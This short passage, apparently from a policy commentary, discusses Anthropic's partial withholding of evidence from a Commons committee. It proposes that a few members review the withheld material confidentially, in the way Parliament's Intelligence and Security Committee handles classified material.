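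Anthropic answered the committee and gave a reasonable explanation for removing some of the evidence, since publishing it might speed up what the committee is worried about. But the committee had asked on behalf of people who will have to live with the results, and it can't judge whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already handles secrets of this sort by reading classified material in private and publishing reports with the sensitive parts taken out. Anthropic could offer a few members of the Commons committee a similar arrangement.
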